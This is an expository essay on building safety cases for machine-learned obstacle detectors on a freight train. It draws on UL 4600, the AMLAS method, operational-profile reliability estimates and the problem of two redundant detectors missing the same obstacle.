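A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system in a stated setting, such as "the freight train is acceptably safe on this line at up to 120 km/h". The argument divides the claim into smaller ones until a test report, proof or inspection record can support each of them directly. It also rests on assumptions, for instance that the train meets two obstacles a day. If an assumption is false, every claim that depends on it loses its support.

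Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation with five kinds of step: dividing a claim into parts, making a vague claim precise, calculating a value, attaching evidence, and replacing a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Safety cases for copied models depend on the last step, called *substitution*. The railway tested the trained model but wants to make a claim about the computer on the train, so the tree must include a side-claim that the two are equivalent, with its own evidence.

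The committee that writes a prescriptive standard decides in advance which activities are enough. An applicant for level C under DO-178C shows that its tests ran every statement of the program, and does not have to explain why this makes an aircraft safe. In a safety case, the developer has to give that explanation, and the assessor can reject it. British nuclear regulation requires safety cases, as do some standards for medical devices and air traffic control. A safety case can also cite conformity with a standard as evidence.

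The freedom to choose which safety activities to carry out suits learned components, because no committee yet knows which activities are enough. It also makes a weak safety case harder to spot, because there is no fixed list of activities to check it against.

### UL 4600, a standard for judging the argument

UL 4600 is meant to give assessors something to check. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), it covers road vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and the third edition added trucks. Each part of the standard lists topics, called prompt elements, and the developer must address each one in the safety case or explain why it does not apply. The scope text, reproduced by ANSI, the American standards institute, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for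 an acceptable case.

UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark, and does not mandate any technology. The standard therefore has no equivalent of ISO 26262's table of permitted splits, which allows a fixed reduction in rigour when there is a second channel. A developer that relies on redundancy has to justify the degree of independence it claims between channels. This is more demanding than ASIL decomposition if the assessor examines the justification closely, and less demanding otherwise.

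How closely the assessor looks is therefore important. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, explains that an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The development team's own experts do the substantive technical assessment. For the train, the hardest technical question is how often two detectors miss the same obstacle, and under this arrangement the people who built the detectors would judge the answer.

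### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building the part of the safety case that concerns one learned component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, each with a template argument for the developer to fill in. The activities resemble those in the W-shaped process, but each is done to support a stated claim. The paper's example is a car that has to recognise stop signs.

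In the scoping stage, engineers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the component must do, without mentioning machine learning. They decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and divide by the number of signs the car will pass. In the example, they require the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres, to report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

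Engineers then translate these into requirements for the model that a developer can test. In the example, the model must maintain a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across a table of conditions covering rain, fog, glare, ambient light, and obscured or damaged signs.

A safety case can easily go wrong near the top, in this translation. A detector that finds 90% of the stop signs without any false alarms, and never finds the others, has a mean average precision of 0.90. It passes the model's test but fails the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Even that requirement can hide a missed sign if engineers pool all the frames, because a detector could see 19 signs in every frame and the twentieth in none. Paterson and colleagues require a justification for the threshold, which should catch this sort of mistake. Otherwise, the mistake would carry through to every later stage.

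For data management, the developer argues that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, this requires images of every workable combination of conditions in the table, which lists up to 1,728. The images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so signs not used on British roads have to be removed. Too few images show heavy rain, so synthetic ones make up the shortfall.

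During model learning, developers train many candidates, and several may meet the requirements. They choose the one with the best balance between misses and false alarms, and record why. Rejected models that passed the same tests might have behaved differently on the road, a problem called underspecification.

During verification, a separate team tests the chosen model on data the developers have never seen. Paterson and colleagues want this team to think like an adversary and to collect a higher proportion of difficult cases than occurs naturally, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. Formal methods can add proofs for limited questions, such as how much added fog the model tolerates in each test image.

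In the deployment stage of the example, the team converts the model from TensorFlow to a lighter version for small computers that stores the parameters with fewer digits. It reruns its verification tests on the target hardware to show that the reduced model still meets the three requirements. It also logs its assumptions about the sensors, software libraries and surroundings, and plans how to monitor them. The team repeats this stage whenever it releases an update.

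Monitoring also has to cover more than the component. When a hospital applied AMLAS to a system that assists prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased tissue.

AMLAS provides a sound structure for a single model's safety case. It leaves redundancy to the safety case for the whole system, so its templates do not cover whether a second model fails on the same inputs. Two detectors could each have a complete AMLAS case based on the same labelled images, and the pair could still be little better than either alone. Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that evidence of the method's effectiveness is still limited, and that there is no settled way to justify the data from a safety point of view.

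### From test results to a failure rate

A test set full of difficult cases is good for finding a classifier's weaknesses, but the error rate on it is a poor guide to the error rate in service, where difficult cases are rarer. Dong and colleagues propose a way to estimate the probability that a classifier gets a random input in service wrong. They use the *operational profile*, which records how often each kind of input occurs, and evidence about *robustness*, meaning whether small changes to an input alter the answer.

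The method has four steps.

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. A cell must be small enough that all the inputs in it should have the same label.
2. Estimate from the data how likely an input in service is to fall into each cell.
3. Sample many inputs in each cell and count how often the classifier gets them wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of occurring, and add the results:

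λ = Σ Op*ᵢ* × λ*ᵢ*

Here Op*ᵢ* is the probability of cell *i*, λ*ᵢ* is the error rate within it, and λ is the probability of misclassifying the next input.

This works directly when an input is two numbers. Images have too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and examined only a sample of small regions around existing images. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the model.

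| Classifier | Errors on the test set | Estimated misclassification rate |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square (two numbers) | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary training | 8.5% | 32% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial training | 16% | 9.7% |

For the photographs, which model is better depends on the measure. Adversarial training nearly doubled the test errors but cut the estimated rate by more than two-thirds. A safety case that reported only one of these measures could therefore be used to justify either model.

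The low estimates for the points and digits are doubtful. The method assumes that the test set is representative of the inputs the model will receive in service. If it is, the test error rate is already a fair estimate, and a figure fifty times lower needs explaining. One likely reason is that the digit calculation sampled 70,000 regions, the number of images in the whole dataset, so it probably included the training images, which the model had learned to classify correctly.

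In cells that contain no labelled data, the method takes the classifier's own majority answer as the correct label, so a model that is wrong throughout such a cell would receive a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong when the model does worse than guessing in some regions. For images, the method examines only regions around collected pictures, so a tarpaulin that is missing from the data contributes nothing to λ.

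The published confidence limit is also hard to interpret. For the points, the 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. Applying the paper's formula to its published variance gives 0.0088. The table may label standard deviations as variances, which would explain the difference. Either way, the bound accounts for sampling error but not for the risk that an assumption is false.

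Dong and colleagues also tried the method on robots running the object detector YOLOv3. For a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, adversarial training lowered the average precision from 0.92 to 0.85 but improved the estimated reliability. For a wheeled robot reading traffic signs, the average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and they warn that such a large loss can make reliability worse.

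The method of deriving the target is probably the most transferable part. Engineers list what could go wrong in the vehicle, trace each hazard back to component failures in a fault tree, and adjust the permitted rate of each failure until the total is tolerable. The train's safety case needs the same analysis.

### A safety case for the train with two detectors

The freight train's limit of 10⁻⁷ misses per hour allows 1.2 misses per million obstacles, and two independent detectors would account for 1.0 of these. All other failures, including unfaithful copies, hardware faults and voter mistakes, can together cause at most 0.2 misses per million obstacles, or 1 in 5 million. The safety case needs six claims to support this total.

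**Each trained model meets its requirements.** The evidence is a test on about 20,000 independently chosen obstacles with no more than 12 misses, along with records of where the images and labels came from. The claim's main weakness is that the test may not contain some obstacle, or that the annotators may have overlooked one in both the training and the test images. More test images from the same source would not address this weakness, so the railway needs a second source, such as maintenance crews' reports of objects found on the track.

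To support the claim that every deployed copy behaves like the model that passed, engineers can show a bit-for-bit match on recorded images, prove that no calculation overflows, and verify a checksum on every train. There is little room for a loose error margin. If deployment made each detector miss just 1 more obstacle in 10,000, its miss rate would rise from 1 to 1.1 in 1,000. Two independent detectors would then both miss 1.21 obstacles per million, which alone exceeds the whole allowance.

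The strongest objection is that the comparison gives both models the same stored files, whereas images on the train come through a lens, a camera chip and preprocessing software. The two models can agree perfectly on the files even if the images from the camera differ from the training images. Engineers would have to repeat the labelled tests with images from the installed cameras.

**The train detects hardware faults in time.** Two different detectors can disagree even when neither has a hardware fault, so each needs an identical copy for comparison. *Safety Architecture & Redundancy Patterns* (2025), a university lecture by the safety engineer Philip Koopman, distinguishes redundancy that detects faults from redundancy that keeps a system running, and describes arrangements that combine them. A safety case should make the same distinction, or a reader may count one pair of boards as protection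 against both hardware faults and learned errors.

The evidence would come from injecting faults and timing the response. Suppose a flipped bit damages a detector's stored parameters so badly that it finds nothing. Until the damage is discovered, the train runs on one detector, and its miss rate is about a thousand times higher. Even if hardware faults could use the whole remaining allowance, a train could spend only about 1.75 hours a year in that condition. If each detector suffered such damage once in 10,000 hours of continuous running, the damage would have to be discovered within an hour on average. The claim would not hold if the comparator had failed without being noticed.

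**The safety case must show that the two detectors rarely miss the same obstacle.** The calculation so far assumes that the detectors miss obstacles independently, and the case is likely to fail on this assumption. Counting the misses they share would test it directly, but a hundred trains would need about 34 years to collect enough data. The assessor can also object that some obstacles are hard for every detector. In the earlier example with difficult obstacles, the pair missed 25 per million, while the permitted rate was 1.2 per million.

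A railway could respond by claiming less for the pair of detectors. It could run the train more slowly, keep a driver on board, use the pair for a function that needs only SIL 1 or SIL 2, or, on slow lines, replace one detector with a simple checker.

**Merging the two detectors' outputs creates no new hazard.** A voter that brakes when either detector reports an obstacle can be a very short program, so engineers can specify it completely and perhaps prove it correct. Proof is the practical option because testing would take about 15 million detections to show that the voter loses fewer than 1 in 5 million.

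False alarms are the main threat because they tempt engineers to complicate the voter. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving golf cart that combined a learned detector, a stereo camera and LiDAR. In laboratory tests, the combined distance measurement was inconsistent from frame to frame, and the cart sometimes braked for a stationary object at a safe distance. It then had to stop completely before it could accelerate again. One proposed remedy was to brake only after several consecutive warnings.

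On a train, this remedy would introduce a hazard, because an obstacle that the detector recognises only in every other frame would never produce three warnings in a row, and the train would not brake. The delay itself would be tolerable, since waiting for three frames at ten images a second adds about 10 metres to the stopping distance at 120 km/h. The tests also showed that simulator evidence should be treated with care. The low detection rate and the forced stop did not appear with a fully virtual version of the cart, and the detector's tendency to classify a picture of a car on a white panel as a bed appeared only in the laboratory.

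Monitoring in service can reveal some false assumptions. For example, cameras can record how much of the running time is at dusk or in fog, and staff can log what they find on the track. A change in surroundings can affect the rate at which two detectors both miss an obstacle more than it affects either detector's own miss rate. Suppose each detector misses one in twenty difficult obstacles, and these make up 1% of obstacles during testing but 3% on a new line. Each detector's miss rate then doubles, from 1 to 2 per 1,000, while the rate at which both miss triples, from 25 to 75 per million. A railway that recalculated only each detector's own rate would underestimate the increase in risk.

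The important assumption, that the detectors seldom fail together, is the hardest to monitor because a joint miss, unlike a disagreement, leaves no record. A hundred trains would meet 73,000 obstacles a year, and each detector would miss about 73 of them. Even if another source recorded every obstacle and showed no joint miss all year, the railway could conclude only that *q* was probably below 4%. If *q* were 2.5%, the railway could expect nearly two joint misses a year, and it might first learn of one from a collision.

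### Against a conventional software case

The same railway already has safety cases for conventional programs, such as the program that applies the brakes when the train exceeds its speed limit. Both kinds of case have a tree of claims, but the trees differ at the bottom.

| | Conventional software | Copied learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | A requirement, the code that implements it, and tests of that code | A measured miss rate for stated conditions, with the data behind it |
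| Meaning of "same" | The same program file; after a change of compiler, the same requirements and tests | The same parameters, and outputs that match exactly or within an error margin |
| Treatment of residual error | Developers fix known faults or justify them individually; software usually gets no failure rate | Developers expect misses and argue that their rate is tolerable |
| Role of diversity | An extra defence against unknown faults, with credit mostly based on judgement | Usually necessary to reach the target, so the case has to show how far failures overlap |
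| Handling of change | Impact analysis confines most retesting to the affected code | Retraining can change any answer, so the behavioural tests start again |

Conventional software has a clear advantage when a system is changed. A programmer who corrects the speed limit for one type of wagon can point to the lines that changed. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that separates normal computer traffic from attacks, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. However, on 784 of the 170,603 test sessions, the new version was wrong where the old one had been right. Judging from the rounded accuracies, retraining corrected about 3,000 errors, but nearly half of the new version's errors were ones the old version had not made.

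Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a learned detector may happen to cover a weakness in the LiDAR channel paired with it. After retraining, the detector may no longer do so, even though it has improved overall and the LiDAR is unchanged. The railway therefore has to repeat its joint tests after an update to either channel.

Conventional safety cases are no stronger on diversity. They too often assumed independence despite the results of the 1986 experiment, and ASIL decomposition still lets engineers claim independence for software largely on judgement. The same issue arises in the nuclear industry, where the US regulator, the NRC, warns that hidden software defects can make several systems, usually identical ones, fail at once. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, argued in July 2023 that diverse systems address only some common causes of failure and make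 a plant more complex (NEI, 2023).

Learned components have a small advantage over conventional software in that it may be easier to check whether two of them fail independently. Because a detector misses perhaps 1 obstacle in 1,000, engineers can collect a few hundred misses and count how many a second detector shares. They can't do this with two flight-control programs that have never failed, although the conventional pair is probably much safer.

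### Diversity as a substitute for trust, and the risk of confirmation bias

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend diversity so that a system depends less on any one learned component. Their advice includes using different training data, model structures and development tools, sensors from different manufacturers, and a test team separate from the developers. They advise against assuming that diverse versions fail independently. They conclude from experiments with conventional programs that adding a second version typically reduces failures by a factor of ten to a hundred.

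A tenfold to hundredfold gain would bring the pair of train detectors to SIL 1 or SIL 2, which is useful but short of what the freight train needs. Expecting a gain that large would also be optimistic for learned models trained on the same data, since Machida's digit networks shared about half their errors. The recommendation is sound as engineering, but putting a figure for the gain in a safety case requires measurements on the particular pair.

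Critics of safety cases, including Leveson, argue that a team that has to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The team may stop once every claim has supporting evidence, even if nobody has searched seriously for a way to break the system. The best-known example is the British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was already safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

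This bias can affect safety cases for copied models in many ways. A team can choose the similarity measure that makes two detectors look most different, or tune a voter on the same images used to test it. It can let a model supply its own labels where data are missing, as Dong and colleagues' method does in empty cells. A near-perfect match between trained and deployed models also looks impressive in a report, although it shows only that the copy repeats the original's mistakes.

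Following a prescriptive standard does not remove the bias, because a team can complete every required activity without asking whether the system is safe. Those activities are unproven for learned components, so a checklist would offer less protection than it does for ordinary code. A safety case at least makes the assumption of independence explicit, so that outsiders can challenge it.

Someone has to be responsible for the attack. AMLAS assigns it to the separate verification team, but only for one model at a time. For a pair of detectors, the railway could hire a team to find obstacles that both miss, with access to both models and freedom to place objects on a test track. The assessor would then have a list of joint failures, a description of how hard the team had searched, and a much better idea of *q* than two separate test reports could give.
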